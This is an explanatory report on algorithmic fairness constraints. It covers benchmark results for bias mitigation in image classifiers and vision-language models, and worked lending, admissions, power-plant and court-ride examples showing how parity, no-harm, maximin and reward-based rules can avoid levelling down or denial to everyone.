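*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether methods for making image classifiers fairer also make them less accurate. LVLMs are large vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These were laboratory tests on public datasets, but they covered many more methods than the Meta audit.

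Each method had to match or improve on an ordinary classifier, $h_0$, which Tan, Hu and Zhang had tuned carefully. A fairer classifier $h$ passes their no-harm test if

$$R_a(h)\le R_a(h_0)\quad\text{for every group } a,$$

where $R_a$ is the average error in group $a$. Harm here means worse predictions for a group, not fewer benefits.

The benchmark has seven datasets, with tasks such as recognising wavy hair in celebrity photographs and malignant growths in skin photographs. The 13 methods include changing the mix of training images, penalising differences between groups during training, and adjusting a finished classifier. One method could not be used on one dataset, which leaves 90 combinations of method and dataset. Tan and colleagues sorted these by whether each group did better or worse on new images than it did with the ordinary classifier. They measured accuracy for most tasks and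 ranking quality for the medical ones.

| Result compared with the ordinary classifier | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Better for both groups | 29 |
| Better for the disadvantaged group, worse for the other | 9 |
| Worse for both groups | 39 |
| Worse for the disadvantaged group, better for the other | 13 |

Of the 90 combinations, 29 improved predictions for both groups, but at most 24 of those also narrowed the gap between the groups. The most successful method, RandAugment, improved results for both groups on all seven datasets but widened the gap on five of them. It makes random changes to the training images, such as rotating them, and uses no information about groups.

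Some of the 39 failures were partial levelling down. On the wavy hair task, a method that penalises differences between groups reduced the accuracy gap from 6.8 to 5.9 percentage points by lowering accuracy from 83.8% to 83.2% in the worse-off group and from 90.5% to 89.1% in the other. Other failures did not reduce the gap between groups. On the same task, a method that selects extra training images lowered accuracy in both groups and widened the gap to 8.9 points.

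Passing the no-harm test during development did not guarantee passing it on new images. Tan and colleagues found that retraining only the classifier's last layer improved results for both groups on all seven datasets when they used the images set aside for choosing a model, but on only two when they used new images.

Tan and colleagues also tested several vision-language models, the newest from 2025, without training them on these tasks, and these models did not solve the problem. On the wavy hair task, Google's Gemma 3 had a smaller accuracy gap between groups than the ordinary classifier, 4.5 points instead of 6.8, but its accuracy was more than 11 points lower in each group. Gemma was not under a fairness constraint, so this is not a case of a constraint causing levelling down, but an evaluator who looked only at the gap would still prefer Gemma to the classifier.

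A few systems came close to a constant policy. In one task, deciding whether a person's face was visible, the correct answer was "no" for 67% of the images. A classifier that always answered "no" would be 67% accurate and score 100 out of 100 on both demographic parity and equalised odds. The method that penalises group differences was 67.0% accurate and scored almost 99 on both. When accuracy is the reward, always answering "no" is the deny-all policy, so this method appears to have come close to total denial, although "no" was only a label here and denied nobody a benefit. The fairness penalty explains little of this, because the ordinary classifier was barely more accurate, at 67.6%, and already scored above 95 on both measures. A version of the vision-language model CLIP, modified to reduce bias, went to the opposite extreme. It was 33% accurate, about what it would get by always answering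 "yes", and scored above 99 on both measures.

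## Which constraints keep the benefit from being withdrawn?

Refusing everyone satisfies an equality constraint because the constraint sets no minimum. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the amount of the benefit, protecting each group from losses, allowing a small gap between groups, or replacing equality with a minimum for each group. The table applies these designs to the lender from the earlier example. Group A has 40 strong and 60 weak applicants, and group B has 100 applicants who each have a 60% chance of repaying. "Parity" means demographic parity.

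| Rule | Loans in A | Loans in B | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Parity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity and a total of 40 loans | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Parity and no harm to either group | 40 | 40 | −20 |
| Approval rates within 10 percentage points | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Highest rate for the worse-off group at which the lender breaks even | 40 | 20 | 0 |

No policy here gives both groups the same approval rate, protects A's 40 loans and also avoids a loss for the lender. Under parity, each loan to a strong applicant in A earns 0.5 but requires a loan to B that loses 1, so 40 such pairs lose 20. The regulator can meet any two of the three conditions. If it gives up protecting A's loans, the result is deny-all. If it accepts the lender's loss of 20, each group gets 40 loans. If it gives up equal approval rates, A can keep its 40 loans and B can get up to 20.

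### Fixing the number of loans

Suppose the regulator orders the lender to make 40 loans, as many as it would make without a constraint, and to approve the same share of each group. The lender approves 20 strong applicants in A and 20 people in B. This redistributes 20 loans from A to B, much as fixing the total number of impressions redistributes them in Baumann's advertising simulation.

The rule also lowers the lender's profit from 20 to −10. The lender would do better to leave the market, which has the same effect on applicants as denying everyone. The rule therefore works only if the regulator can keep the lender in the market, for example by controlling a licence that the lender also needs for more profitable business.

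The rule should set a minimum total number of loans rather than an exact number. If B's applicants had a 75% chance of repaying, parity alone would lead the lender to make 40 loans in each group, or 80 in total. A rule fixing the total at exactly 40 would prevent 40 of those loans.

A quota costs the lender more when the fairness constraint also stops it from using what it knows about applicants. If the constraint permits only constant policies, the lender must distribute the 40 loans by lottery. On average, 8 go to strong applicants in A, 12 to weak applicants in A and 20 to applicants in B, and the lender loses 34 instead of 10.

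### Protecting each group from losses

A no-harm constraint requires that no group ends up worse off than under a stated baseline policy. If the baseline is the lender's unconstrained policy, A must get at least 40 loans, but B need not get any. The unconstrained policy already meets this condition, so adding the constraint alone changes nothing, and B still gets no loans.

Baumann suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, which would prevent levelling down the better-off group. (The published wording forbids making any group "better off" than it would be without the fairness requirement, but the argument only works with "worse off".) In the lending example, this requires 40 loans in each group and costs the lender 20. If B's applicants had at least a 70% chance of repaying, the lender could make those 80 loans without a loss, and parity alone would be enough to secure them.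 So in this example the no-harm constraint changes the outcome only when meeting it loses money.

The baseline for measuring harm also matters. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, study a lender that makes two rounds of decisions. They count a policy as harming a group if the group's credit scores over time are lower than they would be under the profit-maximising policy. In one of their scenarios, repaying a loan exhausts the finances of disadvantaged borrowers, so their scores fall whether they repay or default. A profit-maximising lender may still lend to them, and a policy then counts as harmless as long as it lowers their scores no more than that lender would.

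The same scenario contains a clear case of levelling down. Blandin and Kash required the two groups' scores to stay within 0.05 of each other, counting only applicants who were likely to repay at the start. The lender complied partly by making poor decisions about the advantaged group, which lowered its scores, and both groups ended up worse off than under the profit-maximising policy. The overall gap did not improve, because the constraint did not cover applicants who were unlikely to repay. A policy that maximised the lower group's scores helped that group, but at a large cost to the lender. Their remedy is to add bonuses to the lender's reward.

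A regulator must also estimate the baseline and the effects of the new policy. It may know the baseline only from the lender's past decisions, and a lender that expects a no-harm rule can lower that baseline by approving fewer people before the rule takes effect.

### Allowing a small gap

With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, A gets 10 loans, B gets none, and the lender earns 5. A larger tolerance would help A and the lender but never B, as in the earlier example with a tolerance.

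Rolf and colleagues prove that a lender that maximises profit, like this one, either keeps the approval rates it would choose without a constraint or uses up the whole tolerance. If the gap were smaller than the rule allowed, the lender could move one group's rate back towards its most profitable level and earn more. A regulator who sets a tolerance of 10 points should therefore expect a gap of 10 points.

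A tolerance rules out total denial whenever at least one kind of applicant is profitable. If the tolerance is 10 points, the lender can profit by giving every applicant of that kind a 10% chance and refusing everyone else. Every chance lies between 0% and 10%, so no two chances or averages differ by more than 10 points. This argument holds for demographic parity, equality of opportunity, equalised odds and counterfactual fairness. But the guarantee is weak, because the lender may help only a few people, and they may all belong to the group that was already ahead.

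The guarantee disappears if the regulator states the tolerance as a ratio. Suppose B's approval rate must be at least 80% of A's. Every ten loans in A, which earn 5, then require eight loans in B, which lose 8. The lender avoids this loss by refusing everyone, which the rule allows because zero is 80% of zero. In this example, the lender will make loans only if the required ratio is below 50%.

### Raising the worse-off group's approval rate

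Under a *maximin* rule, the decision-maker chooses the policy that is best for whichever group does worst. In the lending example, maximising the lower approval rate with no other condition would mean lending to everyone, at a loss of 170. If the lender must break even, it can use the 20 it earns from A's strong applicants to cover the losses on 20 loans to B. This makes the lower approval rate 20%, the highest the lender can afford.

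Deny-all is wasteful compared with this outcome, in which the lender also makes no profit but 60 people get loans. Parity rules out the better policy because A's approval rate would be twice B's.

Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, note that maximin policies Pareto-dominate policies that give every group the same reward. Suppose some equal policy gives every group a reward of 5. The maximin policy makes the worst-off group's reward as high as possible, so that group gets at least 5, and every other group gets at least as much. The dominance is not always strict, because the groups may do equally well under both policies. The comparison covers only the groups' rewards, and the lender may be worse off.

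A lender that maximises profit won't adopt a maximin rule voluntarily, but the regulator can get the same result by requiring an approval rate of at least 20% in each group. The lender then approves 40 people in A, because those loans are profitable, and 20 in B to meet the minimum. Parity requires a loss-making loan in B for every loan in A, whereas a minimum lets the lender make more loans in A without making more in B. A minimum of 10% would give B 10 loans and leave the lender a profit of 10.

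The regulator needs to know a lot about the lender's finances to set this minimum. At 25%, the lender loses 5 and may leave. Even at 20% it has no reason to stay, and any fixed costs, such as rent, would push it into a loss. The lender also has an incentive to understate how much it earns in A.

A higher approval rate also does not always help the people approved, as the earlier example of excessive lending showed. If repaying raised a credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowered it by 150, each loan to B would lower the borrower's score by 15 points on average.

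### When maximin and equality agree

Maximin and equality often recommend the same policy when the amount of the benefit is fixed. If one group had more than the other, the decision-maker could raise the minimum by transferring some of the benefit to the group with less. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) gives conditions under which maximising the smallest number of qualified people served, relative to group size, is equivalent to equality of opportunity. One condition is that a group always gains from receiving more.

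Equality of opportunity and maximin differ if one group has more qualified members. Suppose a lender with 84 loans to make can see that 66 of A's 100 applicants and 60 of B's would repay. Equality of opportunity gives loans to two thirds of the future repayers in each group, 44 in A and 40 in B. Maximin gives 42 to each group. In this setting, both rules use all the loans.

The original lender doesn't have a fixed number of loans to share out. Its loans to strong applicants in A pay for its loans to B, so making fewer of them leaves less money for B. If the lender must break even, the best policies for the groups range from 40 loans in A and 20 in B to about 53 in A and none in B. The additional loans in A go to weak applicants, and each costs the lender as much as 1.5 loans to B.

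*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) compares several rules for choosing from such a range. The maximin rule picks 40 loans in A and 20 in B. *Minimax regret* compares each group's result with the best it could have had and minimises the larger shortfall. It picks about 45 loans in A and 12 in B, which leaves each group 8 loans short of its best. None of these rules picks deny-all, but minimax regret gives the worse-off group 8 fewer loans than maximin does in order to reduce the better-off group's shortfall.

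### Minimum rewards in repeated decisions

Eaton and colleagues extend the idea of a minimum to *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns to make a sequence of decisions that maximises its total reward. They solve

$$\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim D}[V^{\text{tot}}(\pi)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim D}[V^g(\pi)]\ge\alpha\ \text{ for every group } g.$$

Here $V^{\text{tot}}(\pi)$ is the total reward from policy $\pi$, $V^g(\pi)$ is the part that goes to group $g$, and $\alpha$ is the minimum. The system draws its policy at random from a distribution $D$. To find $D$, the algorithm repeatedly identifies the group furthest below its minimum, increases the reward for serving that group, and looks for a new best policy. It can handle very many overlapping groups, such as every combination of race, gender and income.

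In the experiment, a system moved around a small network whose nodes belonged to three groups. Each step gave a reward of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the group. Without a minimum reward for each group, the system went to a node in the group with the highest reward and stayed there, so the other groups got almost nothing. Eaton and colleagues then required an average reward of at least 0.04 per step for each group, and the algorithm met this requirement after a few iterations.

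Raising the minimum lowers the total reward. If we ignore the time spent moving between groups, the system must spend 40% of its steps in the lowest-reward group and 20% in the middle one, which reduces its average reward from 0.3 to 0.2. The highest possible minimum is about 0.055, where all three groups get the same amount and the average reward is about 0.16. In Eaton and colleagues' results, total reward also falls as the minimum rises, until the groups are equal.

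The guarantee applies only to the average over the policies in $D$. If one policy serves only A, another serves only B, and the system picks between them at random, both groups may reach their minimum on average even though one gets nothing in each run. Eaton and colleagues suggest penalising each policy for falling short, without giving credit for exceeding the minimum elsewhere.

Some minimums are impossible to meet. A minimum of zero can always be met in this setting, but it does not rule out denying everyone. The method also splits a single reward among the groups, so it assumes that whatever increases the decision-maker's reward from a group is also good for that group. A lender that used its own profit as the reward would conclude that group B does best with no loans.

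### The fairest policy that is not dominated

Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, reverse the usual order of the problem. Instead of imposing fairness and then maximising welfare, they discard every policy that is Pareto-dominated for the groups and choose the fairest of the rest. The welfare of group $s$ is the average improvement that the policy brings its members:

$$W_s(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[(Y(1)-Y(0))\,\pi(X,S)\mid S=s\right].$$

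$Y(1)$ is a person's outcome with the benefit, $Y(0)$ is the outcome without it, and $S$ is the person's group. The decision-maker can define unfairness as, for example, the gap between the groups' welfare or between their chances of getting the benefit.

Viviano and Bradic use an example to explain why this order is needed. In it, everyone within each group looks alike, and the number of places is capped. Treating nobody has zero unfairness because neither group gains anything, but it leaves empty places that could have helped someone, so their method discards it.

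Suppose a training course has places for 40% of applicants, who come from two equally large groups, A and B. A place raises earnings by £3,000 for members of A and £1,000 for members of B. The method admits 20% of A and 60% of B, which fills the course and gives each group an average gain of £600. With places for 80% of applicants, equal gains are impossible unless some places stay empty. The fairest undominated policy admits everyone in B and 60% of A, for average gains of £1,000 and £1,800. The college could equalise the gains by admitting only a third of A, but A would lose and B would gain nothing, so the method rules this out.

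In the lending example, if the lender must break even and a group's approval rate measures its welfare, the method selects 40 loans in A and 20 in B, as maximin does. This protection depends on not making parity a fixed requirement. Viviano and Bradic allow legal constraints to limit the available policies from the start. If the law required both parity and no loss for the lender, deny-all would be the only policy left for the method to choose.

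The search for undominated policies also has a gap. Viviano and Bradic look for policies that maximise some weighted average of the two groups' welfare,

$$\alpha W_1(\pi)+(1-\alpha)W_0(\pi),$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Suppose only three policies are available, and they give the two groups welfare of 10 and 0, 4 and 4, and 0 and 10. None dominates another, and the middle one is perfectly equal. But one of the unequal policies always has a weighted average of at least 5, so the method never considers the equal one. If the decision-maker can choose between the unequal policies by lottery, both groups expect 5 and the problem disappears. It can remain if the rules must be deterministic.

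### Places on a programme for entrepreneurs

Viviano and Bradic applied their method to 335 finalists, 26% of them women, for a North American programme that trains student entrepreneurs. The aim was to choose at most 150 participants so that as many finalists as possible would be working in their start-up after the programme. The table gives the estimated share of finalists who would be doing so under rules that used details such as major, school rank and business experience.

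| Rule for choosing participants | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total, with gender available | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| Maximise the total, without using gender | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| As above, but women must gain at least as much as men on average | 33.1% | 26.5% |
| Fairest undominated rule, by equal chances of a place | 43.3% | 20.8% |

The restrictions in the third row were meant to protect women, but both women and men do worse under them than under the first rule. Viviano and Bradic use such cases to argue that fairness constraints can harm everyone. Here the ban on using gender causes much of the harm, since women do better when the requirement about their gains is added to the ban.

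Compared with the first rule, the last rule raises the share of female finalists working in their start-up by 5.7 percentage points and lowers the share of male finalists by 6.4. Since most finalists are men, the overall share falls from about 30% to 27%. Viviano and Bradic motivate the method with the principle "first do no harm", but it guarantees only that no available policy could help one group without hurting the other, so a group can still lose some of what it had.

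The result also depends on the definition of unfairness. Equalising the chance of a place widened the gap in outcomes between women and men from 10.4 to 22.5 points. When the rules used interviewers' scores and school rank instead, the fairest undominated rule had the same results as maximising the total. These estimates come from a small sample with fewer than 90 women, so the exact figures matter less than the kinds of trade-off they show.

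Balashankar, Lees and colleagues (2019), in *What is Fair?*, had made a similar proposal for classifiers. In a synthetic example, the best classifier with equal accuracy for two groups was right 60% of the time in both, while another was right 71% of the time in one and 63% in the other. Balashankar and colleagues prefer the second. They choose among undominated classifiers by comparing each group's accuracy with the highest that any classifier could achieve for that group. This avoids lowering accuracy for one group to match another that is hard to predict. But if a group is hard to predict because the designers collected poor data about it, its highest achievable accuracy is low too, and the method leaves the gap in place.

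### Cleaner power plants

Some benefits reach several groups at once, unlike a loan, which a lender can give to one person and refuse to another. In *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*, Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026) considered which of 459 American coal-fired power plants should have scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur dioxide from emissions. Wind carries the pollution to many communities, so a scrubber can't benefit only the rich or only the poor. Kim and colleagues combined a model of how the pollution travels with 2005 death rates from 2.2 million records of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans.

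Kim and colleagues compared the poorest quarter of postcode areas with the rest. Almost all scrubbers reduced deaths, but the poorer areas benefited less. Following Viviano and Bradic, they looked for undominated plans within a budget and chose the one with the smallest gap in benefits. This plan had a smaller gap than the one that saved the most lives, but it protected the better-off areas less.

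Kim and colleagues then required that the better-off areas benefit at least as much as under the life-saving plan that cost 20% as much as fitting every plant. Meeting this minimum took at least 30% of the cost of fitting every plant, and matching the life-saving plan at 50% took at least 60%. Fitting every plant would cost about $48.8 billion, so the extra 10 percentage points come to almost $4.9 billion. The gap between the areas was also wider than without the minimum. The minimum therefore protects the group that would otherwise lose, but whoever pays for the scrubbers has to pay more.

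With a budget of 10% of the full cost and no scrubbers installed at the start, the method found no fair plan. Some undominated plan should exist at any budget, even if it is very unequal, so the failure probably comes from how Kim and colleagues set up the search. Even so, an official who takes "no fair plan" as the answer might install no scrubbers.

### Penalising the gap or the worst outcome

A regulator can also give fairness a weight instead of making it an absolute requirement. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, compare two ways of doing this. In both, the lender minimises

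$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{its loss}+\lambda\times\text{unfairness},$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on fairness. The *egalitarian* version measures unfairness by the gap between the groups' rejection rates. The *Rawlsian* version, named after John Rawls, measures it by the higher of the two rates.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a larger Rawlsian weight never lowers either group's approval rate. Rejecting more people in the better-off group doesn't reduce the higher rejection rate, so the lender has no reason to do it. A larger egalitarian weight never lowers the disadvantaged group's approval rate, but it can lower the other group's. The proof assumes that chances of repayment vary continuously within each group.

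The original lending example doesn't meet that assumption, but it shows the same contrast. Suppose the lender subtracts 1.25 from its profit for each percentage point of unfairness. With the egalitarian measure, it could close the gap by adding loans in B, which cost 1 each, or by withdrawing loans from A, which costs 0.5 each. It withdraws them and refuses everyone. With the Rawlsian measure, withdrawing loans from A doesn't reduce the penalty, so the lender adds 40 loans in B. Its profit before the penalty is then −20. The Rawlsian version therefore protects applicants at the lender's expense and doesn't ensure that the lender can afford it.

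Valdrighi and colleagues tested both versions in a simulation based on American credit scores. Both lowered the score Black applicants needed for a loan. The Rawlsian version kept the cut-off for white applicants at about 600, while the egalitarian version raised it to 700 at a weight of about 0.4.

In another simulation, the same people could apply again. In one case, repaying raised a score by 75 points, defaulting lowered it by 150, and being refused lowered it by 50. For each Rawlsian weight below about 0.19, some higher weight was then better for the lender or the worse-off group and worse for neither. At 0.19, the cut-off was about 580 instead of 655 for Black applicants and unchanged for white applicants. The lender gained because lending to applicants just below its usual cut-off cost it little at first, and those who repaid came back with higher scores. Under the egalitarian version,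 the lender did best with no weight on fairness, because it lost more from rejecting white applicants than it gained from approving Black ones.

These results depend on how decisions change people's scores. If a refusal lowers a borrower's score by 50 points, someone with a 45% chance of repaying can expect a score at least as high with a loan as without one. If a refusal doesn't change the score, the borrower needs a 67% chance of repaying.

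The lender's gains can come from harm to borrowers. In another simulation, defaults lowered scores by 150 points and nothing raised them. A lender judged on accuracy became more accurate when it gave some weight to Rawlsian fairness, because lending to people who defaulted lowered their scores and let it correctly reject more of them later. Black applicants' average chance of repaying fell, while the lender's accuracy and the measure of fairness both improved. A lender judged on profit gained nothing from lending this way.

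## Is it better to change the reward or the data?

The rules in the previous section all leave the lender's reward and information unchanged, but a regulator could try to change one of these instead. If the lender gained more from lending to B, or could tell which of B's applicants would repay, refusing everyone might no longer be its best policy. Better data is preferable where it is available, because it can let the lender achieve parity without losing any reward. Changing the reward doesn't require new data, but somebody must decide how much fairness is worth, and the groups may still end up unequal.

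### A bonus for each loan to B

Suppose the lender receives a bonus for each loan it makes in B, on top of its ordinary profit or loss. Amounts are again in units of £100.

| Bonus per loan to B | Loans in A and B without parity | Loans in A and B with parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.4 | 40 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.6 | 40 and 0 | 40 and 40 |
| 1.1 | 40 and 100 | 40 and 40 |
| 2.6 | 40 and 100 | 100 and 100 |

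Under parity, a loan to a strong applicant in A and the matching loan in B together lose 0.5, so a bonus above 0.5 makes the pair profitable. Without parity, each loan in B must be profitable on its own, so the bonus must exceed 1. The lender then approves all 100 of B's applicants, because they look alike. A bonus alone can therefore raise the number of loans in B from 0 to 100, but it can't make the lender prefer 40.

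Forty loans in B lose 40 in total, and someone has to bear that loss. If taxpayers fund the bonus, they pay about 20 under parity, and the lender gives up the 20 it earns in A. Without parity, the lender keeps its 20 and taxpayers pay about 100 for 100 loans, or 40 if the scheme ends after 40 loans. A public lender might not need a payment, because it could treat the bonus as the value it places on a loan to B and accept the financial loss, which a private lender has no reason to do.

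Jørgensen and colleagues prefer to change the objective openly, since a constraint already changes it implicitly. A bonus gives value to the loans themselves, which a parity rule does not. Without a constraint, the lender can again decide on each applicant separately, so a bonus for B doesn't cause anyone in A to lose a loan unless the number of loans is limited.

### Finding out who will repay

Now suppose that B's applicants look alike to the lender, but 40 of them repay 90% of the time and 60 repay 40% of the time, which still averages 60%. If the lender obtains a feature that separates them, such as a record of rent payments, it approves the 40 reliable applicants in each group and earns 40. This policy satisfies parity, so the constraint does not reduce the lender's profit.

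Two other criteria now reduce the lender's profit a little, but neither leads it to deny everyone a loan. The lender's preferred policy reaches 55% of the people in A who would repay and 60% of those in B, so under equality of opportunity the lender cuts its loans in B to about 36. Its profit falls from 40 to about 38. Under equalised odds, its profit falls to about 34.

The *value of information* is how much a piece of information raises the best reward available. For an unconstrained lender, the new feature is worth 20, because profit rises from 20 to 40. For a lender under parity, it is worth 40, because profit rises from 0 to 40. If the data cost 30, only the lender under parity would buy them. A constraint that leads to total denial can therefore give a lender a strong reason to learn more about the applicants it would otherwise refuse.

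Imperfect data can be enough to restart lending. Suppose a test classifies each kind of applicant in B correctly 80% of the time. It marks 44 people as reliable, 32 of them correctly, and about 76% of the 44 repay. An unconstrained lender still refuses them, because it needs an 80% repayment rate to break even. Under parity, the lender approves 40 of them along with the 40 strong applicants in A, and earns about 13. In this example, lending restarts under parity if the test is right more than about 69% of the time, while without parity B gets loans only if that figure is above about 86%.

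Better data can't help if the applicants really are alike. It can also lead a lender to refuse people it would otherwise approve. If everyone in B appears to have an 85% chance of repaying, an unconstrained lender approves them all. If it then learns that half have a 95% chance and half have a 75% chance, it refuses those with a 75% chance.

Better measurement could also help the college with uneven grades, and Jørgensen and colleagues recommend making B's grades more reliable. If they were as reliable as A's, the college would use the same cut-off for both groups and admit 7.9% of each. Satisfying parity and equalised odds would then not reduce the college's reward. A would keep all its places, whereas adding error to A's grades would take away almost half of them. But in that model, counterfactual fairness would still permit only constant policies unless the grades contained no error.

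### When knowing someone's group pays

Jørgensen and colleagues use the value of information to decide whether a reward is fair. First, they choose some *essential features*, which a decision-maker could legitimately use even if they were strongly correlated with group membership. They then imagine that the decision-maker knows these features. If also knowing the applicant's group would still increase the best attainable reward, the reward is unfair. *Value-of-information fairness* therefore requires

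$$\max_{\pi(F,S)}\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]=\max_{\pi(F)}\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}],$$

where $F$ stands for the essential features and $S$ for group membership. The left side is the best reward from a policy that uses both, and the right side is the best from a policy that uses only $F$. Once the reward passes this test, the decision-maker simply maximises it using whatever information is available.

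The essential features may be ones nobody can observe at the time of the decision. Suppose a college values ability, but grades understate ability by five points in one group and overstate it by five in the other. If the college knew each applicant's ability, group membership would be useless, so the reward is fair. In practice the college sees only grades, and the best policy uses group membership to correct them. The test therefore allows a policy to treat groups differently, but forbids a reward that would make group membership valuable even to a college that knew everyone's ability.

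If repayment is the essential feature, the lender's profit also passes the test, because once the lender knows whether someone will repay, their group makes no difference to its profit. The recommended policy is then the unconstrained one, with 40 loans in A and none in B. This avoids levelling down but does nothing for B unless the lender gets better data.

### Parental leave

Jørgensen and colleagues give an example of a reward that fails. An employer hires people on the basis of their applications and wants as many satisfied customers as possible. The number of customers a new employee satisfies is the quality of their work multiplied by the hours they work. People who take parental leave work fewer hours, so even an employer who knew the quality of everyone's work could gain by predicting who would take leave, perhaps from age and gender. European Union law forbids treating workers less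 favourably for taking parental leave, and Jørgensen and colleagues consider this reward arguably incompatible with that law.

Counterfactual fairness does not rule out the problem. In the example, taking leave has no causal effect on the application, because the application comes first. Every policy that uses only the application is therefore counterfactually fair, including one that screens out applicants who seem likely to become parents.

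The proposed solution is to compare each person's hours with the average for people who take the same amount of leave:

$$\text{quality}\times\left(\text{hours}-\mathbb{E}[\text{hours}\mid\text{leave}]\right).$$

Suppose employees average 1,200 hours in their first year if they take leave and 1,600 if they don't. Someone who takes leave and works 1,250 hours then scores the same as an equally good worker who takes no leave and works 1,650.

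This formula passes the test, but if hours depend only on leave and chance, the bracket averages zero for every applicant, so the employer is indifferent between hiring everyone, hiring at random and hiring nobody. Adding the average hours of all employees back into the bracket solves this, because the employer then prefers applicants whose work is likely to be better. If that average is 1,500, both people in the example count as working 1,550 hours. A reward based on quality alone would also pass the test.

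### Constraints can leave a bad reward in place

Jørgensen and colleagues also describe a college that observes applicants' abilities but cares only about group membership. It gains 0.5 for each student it admits from the favoured group and loses 0.5 for each student it admits from the disfavoured group. The groups have the same average ability, but abilities vary more in the disfavoured group.

The college can satisfy equalised odds by admitting everyone whose ability is within about 1.18 of the average and rejecting everyone else, including the most able applicants. Abilities in the middle of the range are more common in the favoured group, so the college admits about 76% of that group and 60% of the other. The college treats equally able people alike but still uses ability to discriminate between the groups. Replacing the reward with one based on ability would remove the incentive to do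 this.

The fairness test also has trivial solutions. A reward that stays the same whatever the decision-maker does would pass, because no information could improve it. A hospital that preferred the least qualified doctors would also pass if qualifications were the essential feature. To avoid a constant reward, Jørgensen and colleagues look for the fair reward closest to the original. They say the hospital needs to reconsider what it originally wanted.

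### How large should a college's bonus be?

In a simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues, a college admits exactly half of 100,000 applicants to study mathematics and wants as many as possible to graduate. About a third of applicants belong to a disadvantaged minority. The college knows each applicant's group, mathematics test score and résumé score.

The size of the bonus depends on which feature is essential. If graduation is essential, the reward is already fair and needs no bonus. But if the college had no résumé scores, it would require higher test scores from minority applicants, because they are less likely to graduate than majority applicants with the same test score. Jørgensen and colleagues think many people would find this unfair, so they make the test score essential instead.

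Counting graduates then fails the test, because group membership helps predict graduation even when the college knows the test score. So they subtract 0.07 of a graduate for each majority student admitted. Since the number of places is fixed, this amounts to a bonus of 0.07 for each minority student. They choose the amount so that a college using only test scores would gain nothing from also knowing applicants' groups. They then use all the available information to find the best policy under the new reward.

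| | Original reward | Modified reward |
|---|---|---|
| Students who graduate | 25,670 | 25,573 |
| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority students who graduate | 5,067 | 5,461 |

In the run shown, the college loses 97 graduates, or about 0.4%, and admits 2,057 more minority students. The minority's admission rate rises from about 33% to 39%, and the majority's falls from about 58% to 55%. This redistributes admissions from the majority to the minority, but the rates are still unequal. Over 100 runs, the college lost 76 graduates on average and admitted 2,089 more minority students.

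Nilforoshan and colleagues also recommend a bonus for diversity, but they leave its size to the decision-maker. Jørgensen and colleagues offer their test as a principled way to set it. But the choice between graduation and test scores determines whether the bonus is zero or 0.07, and Jørgensen and colleagues make that choice partly by asking which incentives seem unfair. Their method replaces a judgement about the size of the bonus with one about which features are legitimate, which may be easier to debate but still has no technical answer.

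Jørgensen and colleagues also applied the method to data on COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The original reward was accuracy, and the essential feature was whether the charge was a misdemeanour or a felony. Race improved predictions even when the charge was known, so the reward failed the test. They added a penalty for predicting high risks for Black defendants, which averaged 0.27 across 20 random divisions of the data. If accuracy is measured by squared error, a penalty of λ lowers the best prediction by λ/2, so a penalty of 0.27 lowers it by about 13 percentage points.

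The average predicted risk for Black defendants fell from 56% to 44%, while the average for white defendants stayed at 43%. This nearly closed the gap without raising either group's average. The mean squared error rose from 0.205 to 0.215, compared with 0.250 for giving everyone the same prediction. But the new scores are no longer the model's best estimates of risk, so a judge who read them as probabilities would be misled about Black defendants.

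### Asking people about the trade-off

Another way to set the weights is to ask people which outcomes they prefer. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach consequentialist because it judges policies by their results instead of requiring them to satisfy a fixed rule.

The example is a hypothetical programme that gives people free rides to court. In the United States, missing a court date can lead to arrest and weeks in jail. An agency that wanted to prevent as many missed dates as possible would give rides to the people whose chance of attending rose most per dollar spent. That favours people who live near the court, because their rides are cheaper.

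Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated the effects using 65,193 court dates from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California. They assumed that everyone who received a ride would attend and that rides cost $5 per mile each way. With an annual budget of $50,000, the agency would spend an average of $6.86 on each white client and $4.54 on each Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live further away. Requiring equal spending would move money to more expensive rides, so the agency could provide fewer rides and more people would miss court. Equal spending would not deny rides to everyone, because every ride has a positive expected benefit.

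To find out how people weigh these goals, the researchers surveyed 297 Americans about an imaginary county with 5,000 Black and 5,000 white clients, in which Black clients live further from court. Respondents chose among five ways of dividing the budget, each with the highest court attendance possible under that division. Most were willing to accept more missed court dates to spend more on Black clients. Opinions varied widely among both Democrats and Republicans, but the average choice in each party was close to equal spending.

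A rule requiring equal spending would therefore have come close to the average preference here. The argument against the rule is that people might choose differently if equality required giving up more. The survey presented only one set of trade-offs, so we can't tell from it how much their answers would change. It also asked members of the public instead of the clients who might go to jail.

Once the agency knows what people prefer, it chooses the policy that maximises

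$$U(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[r]-\sum_g \lambda_g\left|\mathbb{E}[f\mid g]-\mathbb{E}[f]\right|.$$

Here $r$ is the value of each decision and its result, such as a ride and an attended court date, and $f$ is the quantity to equalise, such as spending per person. The second term measures how far each group's average is from the overall average, and $\lambda_g$ is the weight on that difference. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest showing people the results of different policies and choosing weights that reproduce their preferences. They also show that linear programming can find the best policy quickly.

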